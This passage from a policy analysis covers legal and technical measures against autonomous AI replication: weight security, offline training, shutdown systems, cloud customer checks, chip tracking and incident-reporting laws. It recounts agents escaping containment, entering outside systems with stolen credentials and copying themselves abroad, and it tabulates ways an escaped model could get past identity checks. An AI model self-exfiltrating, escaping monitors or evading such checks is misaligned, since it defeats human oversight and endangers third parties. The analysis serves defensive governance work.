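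American law adds another constraint, because courts might treat model weights as speech. Vagle (2026) considers this unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but argues that any system that licenses weights should include free-speech protections anyway. These would probably be published criteria, a short deadline for decisions and an appeal to a court. Companies caught up in the events of June 2026 would have benefited from all three.

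## Containment and shutdown requirements

To guard against replication, a licence for frontier training should require the developer to keep the weights secure, keep models in training and testing away from open networks, and be able to stop every copy it controls. A legislature could also impose these duties without a licensing system. Each duty needs its own rule because a company can meet one and fail another. For instance, it might guard its weights well and still let its agents reach other people's computers, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident.

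### Keeping the weights secure

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The scale has five security levels (SL), each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough resources behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
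| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

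To reach the middle of the scale, a developer keeps all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and lets very few employees near them. Higher up, it needs special hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. A simple formula shows why such limits help:

transfer time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ connection speed in bits per second

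A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Copying the weights out over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes. A limit of ten megabits a second would extend that to more than nine days, giving the security team a fair chance of noticing. The model's ordinary answers are text, which needs little capacity, so a developer can set the limit low.

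RAND designed its security levels with human thieves in mind. A model that tries to copy its own weights is more like an insider, because it already works on the developer's network, so SL3 is the natural minimum for preventing replication. Even SL3 may be too low for a company that runs its strongest models in large numbers, because RAND measured it against ten professionals, far fewer than the number of agents that cooperated in the Hugging Face incident.

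Governments can't treat SL5 as readily available technology. In 2024 RAND thought that no company could reach it yet, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. But due diligence depends on what a state is capable of, and a leading AI power has such agencies. Its government would have a weak excuse for poorly protecting the most dangerous models if its own experts knew how to protect them better.

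California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it does not set a required level of protection. A legislature could set one by specifying the kind of attacker a developer must withstand, which would go out of date more slowly than a list of security products.

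### Keeping models in training off open networks

OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it contains models during training, largely because its containment failed twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it stopped research models from running code or using tools with internet access until it had checked each job. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. One reason was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

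The second failure came on 20 September, when an agent practising search tasks on an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

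OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the model involved and planned to train a new one from scratch. Later that month, the company said frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the new arrangements most fully. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that OpenAI now places three barriers around a model in training. A sandbox limits which files and tools the model can use, a virtual machine separates its work from the physical computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster blocks internet access. If monitors detect that a model has got through them, they page the security team and automatically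 stop the job.

OpenAI keeps testing these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break them. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these agents have found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. This gives regulators a strong argument for continual testing, because an annual audit would have left any such weakness open for months while the models kept improving.

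Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models reached outside systems because somebody had accidentally given them internet access during testing. A law should make developers confirm that the connection is closed before each run, because a rule about the strength of the barriers would not have caught this mistake.

At OpenAI, isolation also ends before public release, when staff start using a new model in their daily work and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this step as a major change in risk and requires a safety review first. From then on, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. A duty that covered only training would leave this period to the developer's discretion, even though a model with access to the company's infrastructure can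 replicate more easily than one in a sandbox.

### Stopping every copy the developer controls

The failed shutdown in September shows why a developer needs a reliable way to stop its models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes a central system that OpenAI now uses to track every research job that uses a model. When a monitor or a person stops a job, the system marks it as ended. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

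Two features of the design would be worth copying into law. First, the check happens in the shared software that runs the models, so a stop works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include one. Second, if the central system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the models stop producing output by default. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers research jobs. The company's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model offline, so an authority would need to test those too.

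The 35 seconds start when someone orders the halt, and detection takes longer than that. Suppose the terabyte model had begun sending its weights over a gigabit connection, and staff had reacted as they did in September. About 139 gigabytes, or 14% of the model, would have left during the 18 minutes before a person acknowledged the alert and the 35 seconds of the halt. Without a working halt, the whole model would have been gone before anyone intervened. If the alert had come after one minute instead of 15, the loss would have been about 34 gigabytes. A legal time limit should therefore run from the first sign of trouble until everything has stopped, including any programs the model has started and any transfers in progress.

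### Whether a state must require these measures

OpenAI reports that it trains frontier models offline, continually attacks its own barriers and can stop its research models in 35 seconds. If the ICJ's rule on readily available technology carries over to AI, a government that hosts a frontier developer and requires none of these measures can no longer say that it doesn't know what to require.

Safeguards that one very rich company has built may not be readily available to others. Sandboxes, virtual machines and closed networks are ordinary tools of cloud computing, and checking a permission before running a model is not unusual either. Continual testing, in which frontier models attack these safeguards, is harder for a smaller developer, which may have no model strong enough to find the weak points. It could hire a larger company to do the testing, or a public body such as Britain's AI Security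 Institute could provide it. The case for a mandatory halt is therefore the strongest, and the case for isolated training is nearly as strong. Governments would have to phase in continual testing or help to pay for it.

These measures have also failed in practice. A state must still require them, because its duty is one of conduct, but the failures show that a rule has to demand proof that the equipment works. A monthly drill, in which an inspector picks a running job and times how long it takes to stop, might well have exposed the broken shutdown before September. Drills would also reduce the need to trust OpenAI's description of its own systems, which is the source of most public knowledge about them.

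Developers can hardly call such rules unreasonable when OpenAI, one of the largest, is asking for something similar. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, and the companies that host models, to secure the systems they control. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI has already paid for these precautions and would gain if its competitors had to pay too, but that does not show that the precautions are useless.

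The remaining objection to strict isolation is that it slows useful work, which it does. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of its research jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems. It said monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation being monitored, so a company spending $100 million to run the monitored models would pay about $20 million more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass this cost on to customers, though a smaller firm might have to. Some research, such as testing whether an agent can book a journey on a real website, also needs the live internet.

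Part of this burden came from rebuilding systems that were already in use, which a developer that isolates its training from the start would avoid. Models can practise searching on the stored copy of the web, without a live connection. OpenAI also moved its safety research to the new systems first, so the work that was most important to protect from delay had the shortest wait. A university that trains a small model to read X-rays needs none of these measures, so a law could reduce the burden further by tying the strictest rules to capability, as OpenAI does by reserving its own for Astra and for work on cyber skills.

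Cost counts under the ICJ's standard, and a government could reasonably cite it to justify exempting harmless models or giving small companies an extra year. But it is a poor defence for having no rule at all on models that have already broken into other organisations' systems. A common rule would also help keep developers from losing ground to less careful rivals in the same country, which is what they fear most about delay.

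### Shutdown powers in law

In 2024, California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in Senate Bill 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and every modified version under its control. It would also have had to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure, which is sensible because a power company, for example, might depend on the model.

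Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Results with small models since then have supported his argument, but it was a better reason to widen the bill than to have no shutdown rule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

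The bill limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control in response to developers who publish their weights and cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. The limit was fair to those developers, but it also meant that the duty would stop covering a model when it escaped and became dangerous. The bill relied on its security requirements to prevent escapes.

European law requires a stop function, but for a different purpose. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person supervising a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and helping to run electricity or water supplies. If a water company's AI system began opening the wrong valves, the operator could stop it, but that would not affect the same model anywhere else. A frontier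 model isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. Druzin and colleagues observe that the Act does not address the risk of an AI system escaping human control, and consider the practical value of its deactivation rule debatable.

The Act's Article 93 is closer to what preventing replication requires. It lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this with fines. But withdrawal only takes a model off the market, so a developer might keep running it internally. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation, including a breach of the safety duties for very large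 systems. But the minister can't use this power unless there is a violation, and a model can escape from a company that has complied with the law.

American officials have no general power to halt an AI model. The export controls of June 2026 restricted access to two Anthropic models but did not order the company to stop running them. OpenAI decided on both of its pauses itself. To satisfy the duty of prevention, a government would do better to give a named authority the power to halt a model at any stage, including training and internal use, on reasonable evidence that it is escaping or about to escape. The order could expire after a few days unless a court extended it. That would protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns and still let officials act immediately.

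### When copies run on unidentified machines

None of these powers would stop a copy on a machine that nobody has identified. OpenAI's halt works because each job needs approval from the company's own software to run. A copy on a rented server in another country would run on separate software, without needing that approval. Developers can't solve this by building a switch into the model, because weights are only numbers, and whoever runs them controls the program that does the calculation. Somebody has to find the machine, and then its owner or a local authority has to turn it off.

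Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles requires the state where a hazardous activity takes place to develop contingency plans for emergencies, in cooperation, where appropriate, with the states likely to be affected and with international organisations. The articles apply to AI by analogy at best, but the analogy is useful because Article 16 provides for cases where prevention fails. It also places the duty on the state, so a government could not leave the whole plan to the developer.

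A plan for responding to autonomous replication would specify which official can order cloud providers to suspend machines and which foreign counterparts that official should contact. The developer could store a digital fingerprint of each model's weights with the authority, so that providers would know from the first day what to look for. Hospitals and power companies would need to know how to keep working if they had to disconnect from the internet. The plan should also cover services that depend on the original model, since officials may want to shut it down while they investigate, and a hospital that uses it should be warned before that happens.

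Preparation matters because copies can spread faster than governments normally cooperate. In the test by Air and colleagues, a model spread across four countries in under three hours. Even on household devices, where infections might double only every three days, a week's delay would leave about five times as many devices to clean. Two governments could time their response using a harmless file. One would place the file on a rented server in the other's territory and ask the other to find and suspend the machine.

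## Customer checks and monitoring by cloud providers

An authority that wants a rented server switched off must first learn who owns it and who is renting it. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would make cloud providers collect that information before renting out a server, and might prevent an escaped model from renting one. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. The United States proposed them for cloud providers in 2024 but has not put them into force.

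### How the checks would work

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) sets out a basic design in which providers with enough AI chips to pass a threshold would verify each customer's identity and beneficial owner, keep records, and report customers who fit a high-risk profile defined by the government. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Without that check, a customer could hide behind a newly registered company.

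Suppose a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model has $3,000 and tries to rent a server with one data-centre processor. It fills in the provider's form and confirms an email address and a phone number. Under a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, the provider then asks for an identity document and compares it with the customer's face. Models failed at this step in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, often because they tried to draw an ID card from scratch with simple graphics code. Comparing two pictures therefore works only as long as models can't make convincing ones. Providers should instead read the chip in the customer's passport, because a model can forge a photograph of a passport but not the issuing government's digital signature. If the model applies as a company, the company's beneficial owner has to pass the same check.

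After an account is open, the provider can still monitor how many processors the customer uses, how much data moves and who pays, without opening any files. A new customer who runs a processor at full load from the first hour, probes other companies' machines and shares a payment source with six other new accounts deserves a closer look. The provider could also compare stored files with a digital fingerprint of the missing weights, but this would find only exact, unencrypted copies, because changing one number in the file changes an ordinary fingerprint.

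Once the provider has good grounds for suspicion, it should freeze the machine before telling the customer, since a warning would give the copy time to move. It should also preserve the machine's contents, which may show where the copy came from and where it sent other copies. A mistaken freeze could take down a hospital's booking system, so the rule would need to provide for a fast appeal and a way to reach important customers by phone. After the freeze, the provider would report to an authority, which could warn other providers about the documents or payment source the customer used.

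The 2023 scheme was meant for oversight of advanced AI computing, and a threshold suited to training frontier models would be far too high for a rule against replication. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in tests using a single data-centre processor, so the rule would have to cover anyone who rents even one.

### What would get past an identity check

| Method | Result at sign-up | Best chance of catching it later |
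|---|---|---|
| Forged document | May pass if the provider only compares pictures | Confirmation from the office that issued the document |
| Human accomplice | Passes | One person with many accounts, or use that doesn't fit the stated business |
| Stolen account | Passes, because the provider has already checked the real owner | A sudden change in use, or a new identity check before a large order |
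| Reseller | Passes if the provider checks only the reseller | A duty on resellers to check their own customers |
| Cryptocurrency | Fails if the provider still checks identity | Tracing the payment to other accounts |

Paying in cryptocurrency removes the check that a bank would have made on the payer, but the cloud provider can still ask who the customer is. The danger comes from providers that accept cryptocurrency without asking for a name.

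An accomplice defeats the identity check but leaves the police with a name and an address. The accomplice may not know they are helping a model, since it could pose as an employer and pay somebody to open an account, much as criminals recruit people to receive stolen money. Providers could limit the damage by capping how much a new customer can rent in the first month.

Using stolen accounts is the most worrying method in the table because agents already used other people's credentials to enter outside systems in the attack on Hugging Face. KYC does almost nothing to stop this. A provider can do more by requiring a physical security key at login and asking the account holder to confirm any unusual order.

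### The American proposal of 2024

The proposal began as a measure against foreign hackers. According to The Record, Chinese and Russian hackers were renting American servers so that their attacks appeared to come from inside the United States, where the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor networks. President Trump ordered know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers on 19 January 2021. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft three years later, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

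By then the draft also covered AI. The law firm Blank Rome explains that American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run a written programme for identifying customers and report foreigners they knew were training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Commerce could also have barred specific people or countries from American cloud services. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that the draft provided for audits, red-flag notices, and civil and criminal penalties.

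The proposal had two gaps as a defence against replication. The identity checks applied to foreign customers, so a model that posed convincingly as a US customer might have avoided them. The reports on AI covered training, which an escaped model does not need in order to run.

Cloud companies objected strongly, telling the government that the checks would be very expensive and that skilled attackers would get past them with false identities. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that Microsoft criticised "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred programmes in which providers deter abuse through good security practice. Such programmes have an advantage, since they can catch a stolen account, which an identity check can't. But they work after the customer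 has a machine, and a provider that knows nothing about its customers has less information to use when it investigates.

i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) also asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about AI models when deciding what to report. This would save small hosting companies a lot of work, and an honest customer such as a university would certify truthfully. But an AI model that had already given a false name would presumably submit a false certification too.

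*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the draft rule as not finalised, and no final rule has followed. The draft's part on AI training also lost its basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

### American controls on remote access to chips

The US government has since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that in 2009 the Commerce Department decided that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip in Malaysia even if shipping that chip to the company would have required a licence.

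The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the department regulate such access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access "by a foreign person". A model that rents a server for itself may not count as a foreign person. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version also defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

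The department acted before Congress finished, through an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to investigate their customers and who directly or indirectly controls them. Data centres that already serve companies based in those countries have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

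This is the closest thing to a KYC rule for computing that the United States has in force, but it would rarely catch an escaped model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them:

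12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A population of 700 copies, each running on one H100, would stay below the rule's threshold. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and a replicating model has no headquarters.

Congress is meanwhile close to requiring trackable chips. The Chip Security Act would make exported AI chips carry a mechanism that shows whether somebody has diverted them. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

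maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that replies in eight milliseconds is therefore no more than about 800 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated this approach on H100s. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and allows periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, sensibly objects that owners can move chips before an expected inspection.

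Knowing where chips are would help a government find unregistered data centres, whose customers nobody is checking, though it wouldn't reveal which models are running on the chips.

| American measure | Relevance to rented computing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KYC proposal of 2024 | Identity checks on foreign customers | Not finalised |
| Interim rule on remote access | Ownership checks; licences for data centres that supply Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
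| Remote Access Security Act | Power to regulate remote access generally | Passed by the House in January; not law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Includes language on Chinese companies' remote access | Cleared to join the annual defence bill; not law |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Cleared to join the annual defence bill; not law |

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last two bills their final clearance on 3 December. Their prospects are good because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. Before the bills have passed, Nvidia has announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install software that can track Nvidia's processors for American government audits.

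### Rules in China and the European Union

China has gone furthest in identifying internet users. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain customers' real identities before providing services such as internet access and domain registration, and the large Chinese cloud providers verify both individual and corporate customers. The requirement applies however much computing a customer rents, so it is better suited to preventing AI replication than the American threshold.

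The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires domain registries to verify who registers a name. It requires cloud providers to secure their systems, but not to verify who rents a server. An escaped model might therefore face a stricter legal check when registering a domain name than when renting a server.

### What banks' experience suggests

The cost of complying with anti-money-laundering law is tolerable for banks on average, but it takes a larger share of small banks' spending. In a 2020 study of 11 banks, the US Government Accountability Office found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Small hosting companies would probably face the same disadvantage. A government could reduce it by offering a free service that confirms whether an identity document is genuine.

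False alarms are a more serious problem. Europol reported in 2017 that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10% of the suspicious-transaction reports they received. Some of the rest may have been justified reports that nobody had time to read, which would be just as bad for a system that has to react within hours.

False alarms could be a bigger problem for cloud providers than for banks, because escaped models would be much rarer than money launderers. A provider might have a million accounts, ten of them controlled by escaped models. If its software detected nine of the ten but also flagged 1% of innocent customers, it would produce about 10,000 alerts, only nine of them real. If the provider checked only the 5,000 accounts opened in the past month that use data-centre processors, it would get about 50 false alarms, which a small team could work through in a day. This narrower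 check would miss older accounts that a model had stolen, which need separate login security.

Criminals have also got around checks on company ownership. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which suggests that enforcement matters more than a country's reputation. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal to change American rules, including how often banks must collect ownership information.

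KYC can still be useful for computing despite these results. A bank check fails if a launderer finds one careless bank, because money is useful anywhere. An AI copy also needs only one careless provider to survive, but it needs many machines to spread, so each provider that refuses it slows it down.

### Privacy

Customer records are sensitive. In *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), the law firm Wiley warned that the original order could expand the government's ability to monitor and track internet users. The records it listed included customers' national identification numbers, means of payment and the IP addresses they logged in from. A thief who stole such a database could impersonate thousands of people, and a dissident who runs a website from abroad might reasonably fear that a hostile government would obtain it. China's real-name rules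 show that a state can also use identity checks to find its critics.

Much of this danger depends on who has to register. Hosting an ordinary website doesn't require a data-centre processor, so under a rule limited to those processors, most bloggers and campaigners wouldn't have to register. The provider could keep the records itself and hand them over only when it files a suspicious-activity report or receives a court order. It could also delete the scanned passport after checking it and keep only the result.

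Narrow rules can miss agents that copy only their text files, because these agents can run on cheap servers without such processors. But extending identity checks to every small server would burden millions of people to catch agents that the company hosting the agents' model can already cut off.

Monitoring is harder to defend than identification if it involves reading customers' files. Usage and payment data should be enough to begin an inquiry, and the law could require an official's approval before the provider looks further. Without checks by providers, customers may face more intrusive monitoring, since a government that can't ask a company who rented a server has more reason to watch the network itself. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the technique for locating chips protects privacy. That is plausible for a signal that reveals only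 roughly where a chip is, but much less plausible for software that also records what the chip does.

### Machines with no customer to check

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules don't cover hijacked servers or household devices like those in Anthropic's experiments, because copies can run there without an account. They also don't cover privately owned hardware, since someone with a few powerful processors can run a copy at home without asking anyone.

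Displacement to other countries is easier to address. If one state requires identity checks and its neighbour doesn't, an escaped model can rent computing power there, and the neighbour may become a state of convenience, chosen for its lighter rules. Banking has the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Computing has no equivalent, but the United States plans to do something similar on its own. Under the American rule of November 2026, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. Those penalties protect an export policy aimed mainly at China, and a country could avoid them while doing nothing about replication.

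### Why the checks matter most for host states

A state with data centres but no frontier developer has no training runs to license or developer's weights to protect. Cloud providers may be the only companies on its territory that can interrupt replication and that the government can easily regulate. Customer checks are therefore the main preventive measure available to it.

Proper customer records would also let the authority act on a warning. Suppose a developer abroad reports at nine in the morning that a model escaped overnight and is probably renting servers in the country. The authority could ask each provider which customers joined since midnight and rented processors large enough to run the model, and it might have a list of 40 accounts by noon. Without those records, it would have only email addresses, including some the model had invented.

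Avoiding reports of suspicious accounts is a poor legal strategy for a government, although it has an incentive to do so. Under the Corfu Channel rule, a state's responsibility depends on what it knew, and without reports nobody can prove that the government ignored one. But the court inferred Albania's knowledge from the circumstances, and a similar inference would be easier against a state that had deliberately avoided learning who was using its data centres. Records can also help a careful government by showing when it received a warning and how quickly it acted.

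Some of the states most concerned could start with modest effort. The November rule lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher risk of chip diversion, and data centres there that want American chips already have reason to establish who owns their customers. A national law could build on that work by requiring an identity check for every customer who rents a data-centre processor and by creating an office that answers foreign warnings at any hour.

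## Incident reporting and transparency laws

Incident reporting laws require developers to tell an authority about dangerous events within a set time. These laws matter because the developer will often be the first to know that a model has escaped, and an office that responds to warnings from abroad is useful only if somebody sends them. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. All three define an incident so narrowly that most escapes would go unreported.

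### Why a state needs reports

Under the Corfu Channel rule, a state is responsible for what it knew or should have known about. Albania only had to watch its own coast, but a government can't see into a developer's network. Even the developer may miss what is happening there, as OpenAI did during the attack on Hugging Face. Unless the law requires companies to report incidents, officials may learn that an AI has escaped only when a foreign hospital it has damaged tells them.

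A government without a reporting rule could hardly use its ignorance as a defence, because the ICJ expects states to seek the information they need. But reports also create legal risk for the state, because each one proves that officials knew of a danger and when they learned of it. A court would judge how they responded from that point on.

### What a reporting duty has to settle

Whether a government learns that a model has sent its own weights to an unknown server depends first on what triggers the duty to report. A law can require a report only after harm occurs, which is easy to recognise but too late for prevention. Or it can require reports of warning events, such as unauthorised copying of weights, a model reaching a network it should not have reached, or tampering with monitoring. This produces more reports, including some about events that would not have led to harm.

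The developer is the obvious company to file a report, since it knows which weights are missing. But a cloud provider or a victim may notice the copy first, and a law that binds only developers would not require either of them to report it.

Reporting deadlines matter because copies multiply. If infected household devices doubled every three days, the pace used earlier for Anthropic's forecast, there would be twice as many after 72 hours and 32 times as many after 15 days. The first report should therefore be short and early, with the explanation to follow. European aviation law works roughly this way, giving people 72 hours to report a serious occurrence and the airline 30 days to send the regulator its first analysis.

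The report should go to an office that is staffed around the clock and can order a halt or quickly reach an authority that can. The office must keep some details secret, because a report may describe a security hole that the company hasn't closed yet. Once the report arrives, someone has to read it, decide how urgent it is and warn whoever is in danger.

### Three American state laws

The three laws share most of their text. They cover developers of frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and impose their heavier duties only on "large" developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

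The compute threshold excludes many models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Qwen model that copied itself across four countries is also far below the threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models.

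Each law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety policy. The policy must cover how the company tests for catastrophic capabilities, secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Officials can then see what the company has dropped, but they don't get time to object before the change takes effect. New York, unlike California, requires the policy to describe these matters "in detail". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit.

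Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This second duty is more useful for preventing replication, which could happen long before release. An official who read that a model had become good at escaping sandboxes could ask questions before it escaped. In California, however, the developer can choose a different schedule by informing the state in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to one.

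The laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

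The last category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An escaped model that stole $900 million without hurting anyone would apparently fall outside the second category.

All frontier developers must report these incidents, whatever their revenue, but only large ones face fines for not reporting. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also takes effect in January 2027, although its safety-policy and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts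 Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). During 2027, Illinois will therefore have incident reports but no published policies to compare them with.

### How fast developers must report

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days.

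| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
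| All three states | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights by a person or by the model | 5 days | Same | Same |
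| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | Same |

The Code also calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The American laws let a developer amend its report but don't require it to.

In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when a company has reason to believe that an incident has happened. California's period begins on "discovering" the incident, which is vaguer. A company might argue that it had discovered nothing until its lawyers decided that the event met the definition, which could take longer than the 15-day reporting period.

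A five-day deadline for reporting exfiltration is slow for a model that can copy itself to another country in an hour, but it is still far better than the American rules, under which the same event may never have to be reported.

### Three test cases

In the first case, an agent escapes its test environment, reads some public websites and harms nobody. In the second, a model copies its weights to a server outside the company, but the copy has not yet done anything. The third case is a near miss. In March, a model tries to send its weights to a rented server, but the transfer fails because the server is offline. An engineer finds the attempt in the logs in August.

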